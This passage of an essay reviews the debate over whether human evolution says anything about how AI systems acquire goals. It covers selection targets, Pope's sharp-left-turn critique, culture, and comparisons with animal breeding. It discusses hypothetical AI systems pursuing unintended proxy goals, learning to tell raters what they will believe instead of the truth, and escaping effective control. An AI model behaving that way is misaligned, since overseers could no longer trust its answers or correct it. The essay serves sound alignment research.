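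Cannell answered that selection acts at several levels. A species consists of many local populations with limited mixing between them. If a harmful gene spreads through one population, that population shrinks, and populations without the gene can take its place. He pointed to the defences organisms have against viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the organism's expense. He argued that in the long run a gene like A creates pressure for such defences.

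His answer would change the model's result if the local populations were separate enough and the healthy ones replaced the others faster than gene A could reach them. TekhneMakre accepted that whole groups and species can compete, but thought that by far most of the selection that shaped humans took place among members of the same species. He also thought that Cannell was choosing the target after seeing the result. If we can declare the most striking product of any search to be its target, every search counts as a success.

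Selection could be defined even more broadly, without reference to genes, as favouring whatever tends to exist, including ideas that people remember and tools that they copy. By that standard, humans could be doing extremely well without having fifty children each, because they may spread to other stars and last for a very long time. TekhneMakre's objection applies even more strongly to this definition, since almost any lasting outcome would count as a success. Success by this standard is also weak evidence about goals, because survival and expansion are useful for nearly every purpose, and a species that wanted something quite different would probably seek them too. An AI system could meet this standard just by surviving, so the standard gives AI developers little reassurance.

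### Results and intentions

In the dialogue, TekhneMakre moved the argument from species to individuals. Few men are very interested in donating sperm, and many people deliberately avoid pregnancy even though they could raise children. He feels revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of him, and hopes for a future that no longer revolves around copying DNA.

Sperm donation is a vivid example because it takes so little effort. A man with two children who had 200 more through sperm banks would multiply his offspring by about a hundred, and some ordinary donors do have hundreds of children. A commenter on Sotala's essay pointed out that its readers know they could do the same but don't.

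Cannell does not think such cases matter. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection works through the failure of the rest. The result is the same whether an animal left no offspring because it died young or because it chose not to have any. TekhneMakre replied that the reason matters a great deal for understanding what the animal was trying to do, since someone who tries to have children and cannot is still pursuing reproduction.

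They also disagree about why there are so many people. TekhneMakre attributes the growth to technology, which gives people power to pursue whatever they want, and considers the additional copies of human DNA a temporary by-product. He argues that we learn more about people's goals from what they do once they no longer need to do things merely as a means to something else. Cannell objects to the word "temporary". He says it is circular to count a future collapse as evidence that evolution failed, because the argument was supposed to establish that the collapse would happen. He thinks we should rely only on what has already happened.

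Cannell is right that a predicted extinction is not evidence. But people's present wishes are evidence, as TekhneMakre pointed out, and some people now say they would give up their biological bodies if they could. We can't infer from this what most people will do, but such wishes are relevant to the future, and the record of population growth leaves them out.

Even an agreed record of the past would not settle whether humans stayed close to what evolution selected for. A commenter on Cannell's essay observed that evolution so far looks exactly as it would if the target were copies of literal DNA, or if it were copies of the same information in any material, including a computer. If humans one day moved their minds into computers, the outcome would score zero on the first target and could score very highly on the second. We can't tell from the past which target was the real one, because until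 now both have always given the same result. An AI developer faces the same problem with an AI system's training record.

Cannell also claims that some people do consciously pursue fitness. He mentions men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, and noble families preoccupied with their bloodlines. Another essay defended this claim at length, but its author has since withdrawn the essay and retitled it *Deprecated*. She had argued that some people make every major decision, including their choice of partner and career, with their future children in mind. She offered herself as an example, because during her first pregnancy she had begun to feel that she was part of an organism spanning several generations.

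The commenters who changed her mind argued that caring a great deal about children is different from maximising fitness. A person who maximised fitness would keep searching for new ways to increase it. Even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm are not known to have spent a fortune on surrogate mothers or bribed colleagues to use their sperm. If she had valued relatives in proportion to shared genes, she would also have felt the same kind of concern for her cousins' children before she was pregnant. Her feeling began with pregnancy, so it looks more like an inherited mechanism for attaching mothers to their children.

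By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had changed his position too. He no longer said that humans are misaligned with evolution, on the grounds that evolution does not plan ahead or have preferences about the distant future. He proposed two terms instead. An agent is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it for one thing and it tries to achieve another. It is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it then undermines its maker's goals. In his view, humans are selection-misaligned with the process that produced their species but cannot be values-misaligned with it, because it has no values.

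Humans can be both selection-misaligned and extremely numerous. AI developers, unlike evolution, have goals of their own, so they have to worry about both relationships. Cannell's evidence supports the claim that selection-misalignment need not lead to a bad outcome by the selector's measure, while TekhneMakre's evidence supports the claim that selection does not reliably pass on its criterion as a goal.

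The mismatch between human desires and fitness may even have helped. Cannell thinks that the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, could not have pursued fitness well by calculating it directly. In January 2026, a critic of the evolution analogy argued that selection could presumably have made people far more obsessed with having babies, and that its failure to do so suggests a stronger drive had drawbacks. In his view, people with a weaker drive had more time to maintain a community and think about their surroundings, which eventually led to industrial civilisation and enormous population growth. If our ancestors' reproductive drive had been stronger, there might be fewer people today.

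The critic called this the most speculative part of his case, and another writer objected that nobody could measure such an effect. Selection also has no foresight, so it cannot have kept the reproductive drive moderate in order to suit a future industrial society. At most, selection favored a moderate drive for other reasons, and that drive later happened to suit industrial society. An imperfect proxy would still have produced a better result than direct pursuit of the goal, but partly by luck.

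### Whether selection had a single target

Cannell accepts that evolution had something like a target and says that humans hit it. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* questions whether there was one. Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits, and that the favoured traits keep changing with the environment. For example, dark moths spread in England's polluted cities, but light ones became more common when the air became cleaner.

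Selection can even reverse itself without any outside change. In one of his textbook examples, some bacteria evolve a toxin and its antidote, and kill their competitors. Once only resistant bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With no toxin around, making the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither eventually take over. A strain that makes both can then spread again.

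Sotala uses a breeding experiment to explain what fitness measures in such cases. A breeder who prefers light moths has 100 moths, each with two copies of a colour gene:

- 36 have two light versions of the gene, and the breeder lets all of them breed.
- 48 have one light and one dark version. Three-quarters of them look light enough, so 36 breed.
- 16 have two dark versions. Half look light enough, so 8 breed.

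Each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation. The first group contributes 3,600 light copies, the mixed group contributes 1,800 light and 1,800 dark, and the last group contributes 800 dark. The population started with 120 light and 80 dark copies and now has 5,400 light and 2,600 dark. The fitness of the light version is 5,400/120 = 45, and the fitness of the dark version is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The light version's share has risen from 60% to 67.5%.

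Sotala says it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimising for fitness. She wants light moths, and the figures 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly she favours them. Whatever a breeder chooses will have the highest fitness because she chose it. The calculation is the same if hungry birds remove the dark moths instead. Sotala concludes that natural selection also optimises for traits such as colour, and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so.

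A commenter who defended the analogy accepted the arithmetic but thought that the two cases have different causes. The breeder chooses a colour first, and light moths leave more offspring because she chose light. In nature, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in their surroundings. If the surroundings change, the favoured colour changes with them, but it is still the one that aids reproduction. One could even say that selection had favoured a single rule all along, which is to match the background.

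The defender's explanation is better because it predicts which colour will spread when conditions change, whereas a list of the traits favoured so far does not. But it does not show that fitness is a target in the way winning is for a Go-playing program. Sotala, who makes this comparison, notes that a program in training may benefit from different tactics at different times but is always rewarded for winning. He thinks the bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. This overstates the difference, since the bacteria that spread are always the ones that leave more descendants than their rivals. Yet he is right that selection never favoured human ancestors for representing the idea of fitness and pursuing it. It favoured many separate dispositions, each useful in particular conditions.

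Sotala argues that humans evolved to want sex, but also to want children and to look after them, and that even foragers limited the size of their families. Humans also evolved to value stories, company and a sense of competence, and computer games satisfy these desires in a new way. When someone decides against having children, other evolved desires have outweighed the desire for them, as could also happen in the past. Sotala does not see this as a failure, because selection produced all of these desires.

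The commenter who defended the analogy agreed with nearly all of this, because the warning argument also assumes that the old drives persist. Their persistence is therefore not evidence for either side. The two sides disagree about what evolution selected for. Humans have stayed very close to it if it was the drives themselves, but may have moved a long way from it if it was the reproduction that those drives used to produce.

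Sotala is cautiously hopeful about AI because humans still care about their offspring, one of the things selection favoured most directly. Developers can reward one thing throughout training, so in Sotala's view an AI system might hold to its intended goal even more firmly than people hold to theirs. A constant reward would remove one source of confusion, but a system could still earn it while pursuing any of several goals, and a lasting goal helps developers only if it is the one they intended.

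### Social status as a learned goal

Social status may be the best example of a lasting goal, though nobody is born understanding what counts as status. Eli Tyre points out in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) that high status looks different in every culture. In one place it comes from military success, in another from technical skill or money. Children still learn what counts as status where they live, and many people go on to plan for decades to obtain it, in careers that did not exist in the ancestral environment.

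Tyre narrowed his claim in response to critics. He agrees that evolution did not give people inclusive genetic fitness as a goal. He had previously believed that it could not have, because it could only attach desires to things close to the senses, such as sweet tastes. Male sexual preferences fit this view, since a man who finds a woman attractive usually still does after learning that she is infertile. Status does not seem to fit it, since people work hard for a reputation on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. Tyre infers that evolution can, at least sometimes, make an abstract concept into a long-term goal.

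This would remove one of the explanations for the human outcome. If evolution could attach planning to an abstract idea, then specifying such an idea in a brain was difficult but not impossible. AI developers, who have better tools, might then succeed where evolution did not.

Tyre himself raises the doubt that we may call something status only because humans turned out to pursue it, in which case we have defined the goal to fit the behaviour. People put effort into video-game characters and feel pride in the success of celebrities they have never met. A broad enough idea of status covers all of this, and it is hard to name any social behaviour that would count against it. Inclusive genetic fitness is defined independently of what people want, so failures to pursue it are easy to recognise. Other critics noted that a training process has not succeeded just because its product pursues something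 consistently. Developers who wanted a helpful system and got one that skilfully sought status would have failed.

Steven Byrnes offered another explanation of the behaviour. He thinks the brain rewards people when they sense that someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good when thinking about them. The reward first comes from face-to-face encounters, and learning extends it to similar situations such as online discussions. People then seek many kinds of prestige without an inborn concept of status. Byrnes thinks this mechanism works for certain social goals but could not instil an arbitrary idea such as inclusive genetic fitness.

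The two explanations lead to different predictions about new technology. If people want status itself, a flattering artificial companion should not satisfy them, because its praise does not raise their standing among other people. If they want to feel liked, many may come to prefer such companions, and they would then satisfy their desire for approval without gaining status, just as people now satisfy their desire for sex without reproducing.

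## The view that AI training differs too much from evolution

Both views described so far depend on natural selection and AI training being similar enough that we can learn about one from the other. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks they are too different. In 2022 he argued that evolution is a poor guide to the goals AI systems will acquire. In April 2023 he extended the argument to their abilities in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In another 2023 essay, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he put the chance of doom at around 5%, but he thinks human evolution should not affect that estimate.

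### Learning that dies with the learner

AI training directly adjusts the parameters of the network that will perform the tasks, whereas natural selection affects brains indirectly, by changing how common different genomes are. A genome builds a brain that can learn, with circuits that make some experiences rewarding. The brain then acquires most of its knowledge through within-lifetime learning, the changes that experience makes to it. Human evolution therefore has a slow outer process that shapes genomes and a fast inner process that shapes each brain.

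For most animals, Pope describes the two levels as a cycle:

1. A new generation starts life with slightly different genomes.
2. Its members learn throughout their lives.
3. They die, and what they learned disappears.
4. Some left more offspring than others, so the mix of genetic variants changes slightly.

To show how much disappears in step 3, he supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then takes roughly 1.2 billion learning steps for each step evolution takes.

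Humans avoided part of this loss through culture, because children learn from what earlier generations worked out. If only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives this way, that still amounts to about 120,000 steps, so culture would accumulate information roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do.

The calculation treats one step of learning in a brain as equivalent to one generation of selection. Nobody knows the true ratio, though Pope thinks the brain's steps are probably more informative. Even if a generation of selection were equivalent to a thousand steps of learning, culture would still be about a hundred times faster, so his conclusion would hold.

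Pope uses this to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. In his account, brains improved smoothly as they became larger or more efficient, but for a long time this made little difference. Brains were already very powerful learners, but nearly everything they learned was lost instead of being passed on. Once people could pass on even a small part of what they learned, progress sped up enormously. He argues that this did not require a new kind of general intelligence.

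AI developers do not waste learning on this scale, because that would be a very inefficient use of money. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and use much smaller runs to choose the settings. OpenAI, for example, reported that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Researchers have also experimented with two-level training. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level than on the outer, which is still far below a billion times more. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

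Developers usually train each new leading model from scratch, which looks a little like the death of a generation. Pope replies that each one takes far more computation to train than the last. If each took ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have taken only about 11% as much as the newest. Reusing that work would help, but it would not make progress thousands of times faster.

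He accepts that AI could still advance very quickly. AI systems might speed up AI research, or gather their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He considers the second possibility riskier because a system that repeatedly trains on data it has chosen could move away from human values. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the human change, and easier to study in advance with existing systems.

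The "sharp left turn" also requires an AI's good behaviour to break down as its abilities grow. Pope listed eight techniques for aligning AI systems and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that none of the advances would ruin any of the techniques. He based this prediction on experience and suggested testing it by combining the techniques with the advances. Such tests would provide useful evidence about the kinds of advances people have already made, but much weaker evidence about a system far more capable than any yet built.

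### Two training runs

Pope's other main argument, which concerns goals, is that ancestral and modern humans are the results of separate training runs. The standard mapping treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, but no one alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. A modern person's brain began learning in modern surroundings, and it continues to learn from rewards and from its own mistaken predictions.

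| | Standard mapping | Pope's account |
|---|---|---|
| What undergoes training | Humanity, over many generations | Each brain, over one lifetime |
| The ancestral environment | The training environment | The setting of earlier training runs |
| The modern world | Deployment of the trained system | The setting of new training runs |
| Why modern behaviour differs | The old goals led to new behaviour | New brains learned from different experiences |

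If a chatbot trained on polite conversations becomes rude when users raise a new subject, its politeness has failed to generalise. Suppose instead that a developer trains an untrained network of the same design on rude conversations and gets a rude chatbot. The difference between a chatbot trained to be polite and one trained to be rude does not show how either would handle an unfamiliar subject. If humans are like the second case, their history does not show whether a trained system keeps its goals in new circumstances.

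Pope applies this to ice cream, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of evolved tastes leading people astray. Humans inherited circuits that reward eating sugar, salt and fat. Eating ice cream activates those circuits and makes a person more inclined to eat it again. Food companies profit by making products that activate the circuits even more strongly. On this account, people like ice cream because eating it trained them to, and the lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions.

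Pope adds that this is not easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact behaviour they do not know. A common kind is a second network, trained on human ratings, that scores an AI system's replies. Some of those replies will be unlike anything the raters saw. If the second network gives high scores to a bad new kind of reply, the AI system will learn to produce it, much as people learn to like ice cream. Part of the analogy therefore holds. Human reward circuits evolved in one environment and now operate in another, so the human case tests how well a source of rewards generalises. Pope's argument shows only that the human case does not test the goals of an already trained mind.

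Some human behaviour also changes too quickly for a new upbringing to explain. Millions of American women began taking the contraceptive pill within a few years of its approval in 1960, although they had grown up without it. They used a new option to pursue aims they already had, which resembles what the warning argument predicts for an AI system that gains new abilities. But nobody had raised these women to have as many descendants as possible, so the example does not show people abandoning what their upbringing rewarded.

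Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was not reassured by the retraining argument. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he pointed out that the argument implies a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training. Developers will keep training more capable systems with new data and methods, so he saw no reason to expect the same goals each time. Pope replied that he found this baffling, because training is how programmers influence a system's goals. Both think training determines the outcome, but they disagree about how well developers can predict the result of a given training run.

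### The exploding cars

Pope argues through a story about engineers who want to build very reliable cars. None of their prototypes has ever burst into flames. Someone warns them that more powerful versions will, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns controlled EVO-Inc. and had fitted its cars with landmines instead of hubcaps.

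The engineers can avoid this danger by not using landmines. They may still have to stop their fuel tanks from igniting in a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s crash data will not help them do it. If they drew the wrong lesson from that data, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels and leave the fuel tank as dangerous as before.

Pope thinks that if we understand the mechanism that produced the human outcome, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we should not refer to evolution at all when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. To repeat what happened to humans for the same reasons, developers would have to build an obvious inner learner whose training objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope considers this an obviously dangerous way to build AI.

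Mowshowitz thought these conditions were too strict. He argued that a dangerous inner optimiser would be just as dangerous if nobody had created it deliberately, and that it would need only enough of an advantage to escape effective control, not a billionfold one. He also noted that the outer process does limit human culture to some extent. For example, religious movements that required celibacy limited their own size. But these limits have not kept culture aligned with reproduction, and they work less well now that culture changes quickly.

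Pope answered that the three conditions describe only a repeat of the human event by the same mechanism. He had not claimed that this was the only way AI systems could become misaligned. This makes his position easier to defend, but even if his account is entirely correct, it removes only one reason for fearing AI.

He also reports that people often try to save the comparison by changing what corresponds to what, for example by comparing programmers with evolution. He thinks this fails for a similar reason, because the causes that lead a programmer to choose a training method have little in common with those that gave animals their ways of learning. Cannell's reassuring argument, which compares evolution with the whole technology economy, faces the same objection.

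### Is the human outcome still evidence?

Forecasters often reason from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. No past case works exactly like a new one, so Mowshowitz objected that we would have to throw out almost every reference class if any known difference in mechanism disqualified a case. He also disputed the lesson of the car story. If a company that fitted landmines to its cars had dominated the market and built the world's most capable cars until recently, its record would be some evidence about whether car makers notice obvious dangers.

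Pope replied that this assumes the clowns and other car makers go wrong for the same reasons, which is the point in dispute. He added that most facts are not evidence about most other facts, just as the pattern of dust on his pillow is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear programme. That example is too easy, because nobody would have thought to compare the two. Selection and training both search for systems that perform well, so the comparison between them is at least worth examining in detail.

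Pope also put the disagreement in terms of probability. Let *G* be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimisation tends to cause sharp left turns, and let *H* be the human one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of *G* after learning *H* = odds of *G* before × P(*H* given *G*) / P(*H* given not-*G*).

On Pope's reading, Soares treats *H* as very likely if *G* is true and very unlikely otherwise, which would make *H* strong evidence for *G*. Pope thinks *H* was almost certain either way, because the sudden end of wasted learning explains it without *G*. If so, *H* is very weak evidence for *G*. Suppose *G* has a 50% probability at first and would have made *H* certain. Learning *H* raises that probability to 80% if *H* had a 25% chance without *G*, but only to 50.3% if *H* had a 99% chance.

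Mowshowitz tested whether the human case is evidence about AI at all by imagining that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people had mostly pursued genetic fitness on purpose. He argued that this would have reassured everyone about AI, so what actually happened must be at least slightly worrying. The reasoning is valid, but how worrying the actual outcome is depends on how likely the reassuring one was. Pope considers the reassuring world close to impossible and says it would contradict nearly all his models of how optimisers gain abilities. Pope's confidence therefore depends on his having explained human history correctly.

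### Did culture cause the change?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, challenged that explanation in October 2023. In Pope's cycle, animals lose everything they learn, but many animals pass on information without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Beavers leave dams that shape the lives of later generations. Kulveit asked why, if passing on learning is so useful and common, an enormous benefit from doing more of it would have gone unused until humans appeared.

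Pope answered that these other channels are "saturated", meaning that they give each generation a fixed advantage, whereas human culture increases how much information each generation adds to the total. Suppose genes add 1 unit of useful information per generation, and parents also teach their young a fixed set of skills worth 50 units. After 1,000 generations the total is 1,050, and it still grows by only 1 unit per generation. If, instead of teaching a fixed set of skills, each generation adds 10 units to a culture that the next one inherits in full, while genes still add 1, the total after 1,000 generations is 11,000.

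This answers the examples of beavers and imitation well, but it doesn't explain the most important step. Kulveit replied that, in that case, humans seem to have crossed some threshold that no other species has, and nobody has said what it was or how large. Pope accepted that other factors may have been necessary, such as not living entirely in water. He had set out to explain why progress was so fast once it began, not why it began with humans.

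Kulveit's alternative treats culture as a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread, vary and compete across many brains and outlive the people who hold them. This process ran much faster than genetic evolution and produced advantages that genetic evolution had not, including fire, symbolic communication and trade between specialists. The decisive event may have been the start of this second process, which could have depended on something small. As an illustration, he imagined a fantasy world in which a person can cast a powerful spell by repeating one exact sequence of 128 bits. Creatures in that world might have plenty of capacity to pass on such a sequence for a very long time before anyone discovered it.

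If a sudden jump requires a large stock of wasted learning, AI developers can look for one and be fairly reassured if they don't find it. If a new kind of search can start suddenly and uncover advantages nobody knew about, we can infer less from present training methods about how quickly AI could change. Kulveit does not claim to know which of the two accounts is right. Like Pope, he distrusts strong conclusions drawn from evolution, but he thinks we know too little about what happened to humans to rule out a similar event in AI. He also points out that evolution kept the brains of other species mostly serving fitness, so the human outcome is unusual even among evolved species.

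Kulveit's objection is strongest against the condition in Pope's claim, "if we understand the mechanism". Pope has shown that wasted learning could explain the speed of human progress, but not that it was the whole explanation. A forecaster would need to know that it was before giving the human case no weight.

Kulveit also doubted that AI training is free of waste. In 2023, if a user explained something new to GPT-4, the model could not recall it in a new conversation, whereas a person would remember it. If deployed models could learn much from the text they process, developers may be losing a good deal of learning during use instead of during training.

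### Agents that keep learning

Steven Byrnes thinks much depends on whether AI systems can learn by themselves. According to Mowshowitz, Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that language models could not do this, unlike people and AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. Byrnes expected language models to gain the ability at some point.

In his January 2025 review of the sharp-left-turn debate, Byrnes conceded that evolution is not the tightest analogy for AI development and restated the worry without it. He argued that a system that keeps making discoveries will encounter ideas and options that were absent during its training, and that its good behaviour may not extend to them. This argument does not depend on a genome, a billion steps of learning or the death of a generation, so Pope's objections to the evolutionary analogy do not refute it, although they do mean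 that the human case cannot be used as evidence for it.

The main obstacle to such learning is the difficulty of knowing which results are good. Pope argues that a system can improve itself only where it finds it easier to recognise good work than to produce it. Chess is ideal because the rules determine who won. There is no quick, reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories is better. The lack of such checks would slow autonomous learning in many fields, but not in those where a computer can test the answer, such as much of mathematics and programming.

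An AI system that can learn while in use could restore the two-level structure that Pope says is missing, depending on what the system retains. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, readers discussed models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One commenter suggested that such a chain, on a hard problem, comes close to meeting Pope's three conditions, because the model does a great deal of unsupervised work between training updates.

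Another commenter argued that developers can make training respond to the contents of the reasoning as well as the final answer, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genome. The commenter added that the model starts each chain of reasoning with everything it learned before, including what it knows about human values, while a newborn animal has to learn almost everything. A chain of 100,000 words would also be 12,000 times shorter than Pope's 1.2 billion steps, and writing it does not change the model's parameters.

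An agent whose parameters changed during use would be much closer to the human case. Training would produce a learner, which would then acquire knowledge, and perhaps goals, from experiences that nobody had selected for it. Developers could still examine the agent, restore an earlier version, or change what it is rewarded for, whereas evolution cannot intervene during an animal's life. But these powers help only if developers use them often enough and know what to look for.

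Such an agent could also pass on what it learned much faster than humans do, because a computer can copy its trained parameters to thousands of other agents at once, while a person takes years to absorb what others know. Copying would avoid the losses that slowed human culture, but it would spread a harmful change in goals as easily as useful learning.

The retraining argument is not reassuring for agents that learn while in use. Pope says that modern humans behave differently from their ancestors because they learned in a different environment. By the same reasoning, an agent's behaviour could change if it keeps learning in a new environment after release. Pope might call this further training instead of a failure to generalise, but the developer would still have released a system that behaved well and later found that it no longer did.

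### Blind search and directed search

Selection and gradient descent also differ in how much information they can store. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four chemical letters and so takes 2 bits to record. The whole genome therefore comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

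The genome holds too little information to specify each connection in the brain it builds. If a brain has around 100 trillion connections, the genome contains less than one bit for every 10,000 of them. Brain development therefore has to rely on general rules for growth, a few strong biases, and learning.

Gradient descent also gains far more information per step than natural selection. Selection gains information only from which organisms reproduce. In the simplest calculation, if half of the young survive and selection alone determines which half, each generation yields one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If one in 16 survives, it yields four bits. Accidental deaths reduce these figures. Gradient descent uses every batch of text to compute a separate correction for each of billions of parameters. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares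 accept that it can learn much more from a thousand batches than selection adds to genes in a thousand generations.

A third difference is that mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection then keeps some of them, while gradient descent calculates which changes will help before making them. Pope calls this white-box optimisation because it uses the system's internal workings, whereas black-box methods use only measurements of its performance. He argues that white-box methods give more control even to people who don't understand those workings. He is right about control over the behaviour that training measures, but the gradient will not correct an unintended goal that produces the same behaviour in training as the intended one.

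Blind and directed search can still produce the same result. In 2021, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues analyzed a neural network whose parameters all receive small random mutations, with a simple rule for keeping or rejecting each mutation based on its effect on the loss. They proved that as the mutations become smaller, the network's path approaches gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many separate runs cancels the noise and leaves ordinary gradient descent. In simulations, they also found a close match for mutations of realistic size, in both shallow and deep networks.

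If a mutation is small enough, its effect on the loss depends only on how far it moves the network downhill, meaning in the direction that reduces the loss. Selection keeps the mutations that happen to point slightly downhill and rejects those that point uphill. The sideways parts of the surviving mutations are random, so they cancel out over many runs.

But a network trained by mutation and selection may take far longer to follow the same average path as one trained by gradient descent. Suppose a network has a million parameters, and each mutation changes every parameter by a random amount of typical size 1. Each mutation then has a total length of about 1,000, the square root of a million. If selection keeps only the mutations that point downhill, the survivors move the network about 0.8 units downhill on average, and nearly all of the change is sideways. A gradient step of the same length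 would go entirely downhill, and this gap widens as networks grow.

Whitelam and colleagues' proof also covers a much simpler process than human evolution. It concerns mutations to a network's parameters, with the same loss throughout. Evolution mutates genomes that build brains, in populations that mate and surroundings that change. The brains then do most of their learning during a person's lifetime. The proof weakens the claim that random mutation must lead to different outcomes from gradient descent, but it does not address Pope's main objection, because the process it covers has no inner learner like the brain.

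Yudkowsky and Soares note that natural selection can try entirely different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a structure that programmers have fixed. Selection may therefore sometimes find deeper solutions, although it is much slower.

### Two lessons from a small genome

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the genome is a narrow bottleneck between selection and the brain. They draw opposite lessons from it.

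Critics of the analogy argue that the bottleneck explains why evolution failed to make people want genetic fitness, and why developers might succeed with a different goal. Selection needs variation, but no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could value it more than others did. Pope compares expecting selection to instil this goal to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of its body at takeoff and do not know where the airport is. Gradient descent acts directly on the network throughout training, during which the network will probably develop some concept of human values.

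The first half of this argument matches Yudkowsky's own explanation from 2007, which also began with our ancestors' ignorance of genetic fitness. The second half removes an obstacle, since a system that understands a goal can be trained toward it, but the system could still pursue a different goal. People who learn about genetic fitness at school do not usually make it their purpose in life. Pope would fairly reply that their schooling never rewarded them for doing so, but rewarding the right behaviour does not guarantee that a system adopts the right goal either.

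Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome's limited capacity helped make humans kind. They explain honesty partly by timing, since human ancestors had to appear honest long before they were clever enough to judge which lies were safe, and the genome had no room for a complete guide to profitable lying. Gradient descent is also biased toward simple solutions, but much less strongly. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore expect a different result even if developers could train a network in exactly the environment that shaped humans.

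Suppose an AI system answers a million questions in training, and human raters reward the answers they believe to be true. The raters are wrong about 1% of the questions, so a system that always tells the truth will lose reward on those 10,000. To get the full reward, a system has to say whatever the raters will believe, which requires learning where they go wrong. A system with very little storage might only be able to learn to tell the truth, while one with billions of parameters could also learn the exceptions.

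A network large enough to store a complex goal can therefore also store a complex substitute. In this example, the developers could help by correcting the raters' mistakes, because the substitute has an advantage only where the reward is wrong. If the raters made no mistakes, both systems would give the same answers and earn the same rewards, and the size of the network would not determine which one training produced.

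The account of human honesty is uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares say evolutionary biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits arose, and they expect that at least one vital cause remains undiscovered. If they are wrong about the role of the small genome, AI loses no protection by lacking one. Lions and most other species also build their brains from a genome without acquiring human values, so this bottleneck is not enough to produce honesty or kindness, though it may be necessary.

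## The view that animal breeding and human learning are closer comparisons

Developers choose what to reward in an AI system, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour in humans. Some people who think this difference matters prefer to compare AI training to animal breeding, in which a person decides which animals reproduce. Others prefer to compare it to human learning, through which an infant becomes an adult with particular values.

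### Breeding people for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He shares much of Yudkowsky's worry. He thinks that powerful AI systems have a good chance of disempowering humanity, and that systems with many different motives could all behave well in training. But he calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy", mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He considers animal breeding a better analogy, and thinks it supports only a much more tentative conclusion.

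Christiano imagines breeders selecting humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks the resulting people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until people were very far beyond current human abilities.

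This forecast assumes that the breeders become more capable along with the people they breed. Christiano thinks developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises, so they don't need to train a weak system and then hope that its good behaviour survives a leap in intelligence. In earlier online comments, he suggested that an AI system nearly as capable as the one in training could help to supervise it. In Soares's "sharp left turn" scenario, abilities improve too fast for such training and supervision to keep up, so he and Christiano disagree partly about how suddenly AI will advance.

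Christiano's earlier comments also noted that natural selection was not directed at keeping human motives tied to fitness in new circumstances. A developer who wants a system to care about one thing can train it in situations where that thing and its likely substitutes call for different actions. In the maze example, this would mean including some blue doors. Developers can also create situations in which the system appears to be unobserved. Christiano thought docility would be easier to breed than devotion to some complicated goal, and that there was a reasonable chance people could already breed docile superhumans with known methods.

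Nobody has tried such a breeding programme, and Christiano gives no argument for most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. One researcher who agreed with nearly all of them was uncertain what the programme would produce.

### The superintelligent dog

In January 2026, an essay on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, developed the comparison using dogs. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour in the environments people gave them, rather than for their ability to leave descendants in any environment. Developers similarly choose the texts, tasks and rewards that shape a model. According to the essay, we should therefore ask how well dogs get on with people, not whether they maximise their genetic fitness.

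By that test, dogs are fairly reassuring. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Seeing a human face makes them release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. The essay adds that many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and that most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

Breed, however, explained only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs in a 2022 study by Kathleen Morrill and colleagues, which combined owners' reports on more than 18,000 dogs with DNA from about 2,000 of them. Dogs and wolves differ much more than breeds do, but the early stages of domestication may not have been deliberate. On one common account, tamer wolves fed on scraps near human camps and so left more young, which would be natural selection in surroundings that people happened to create.

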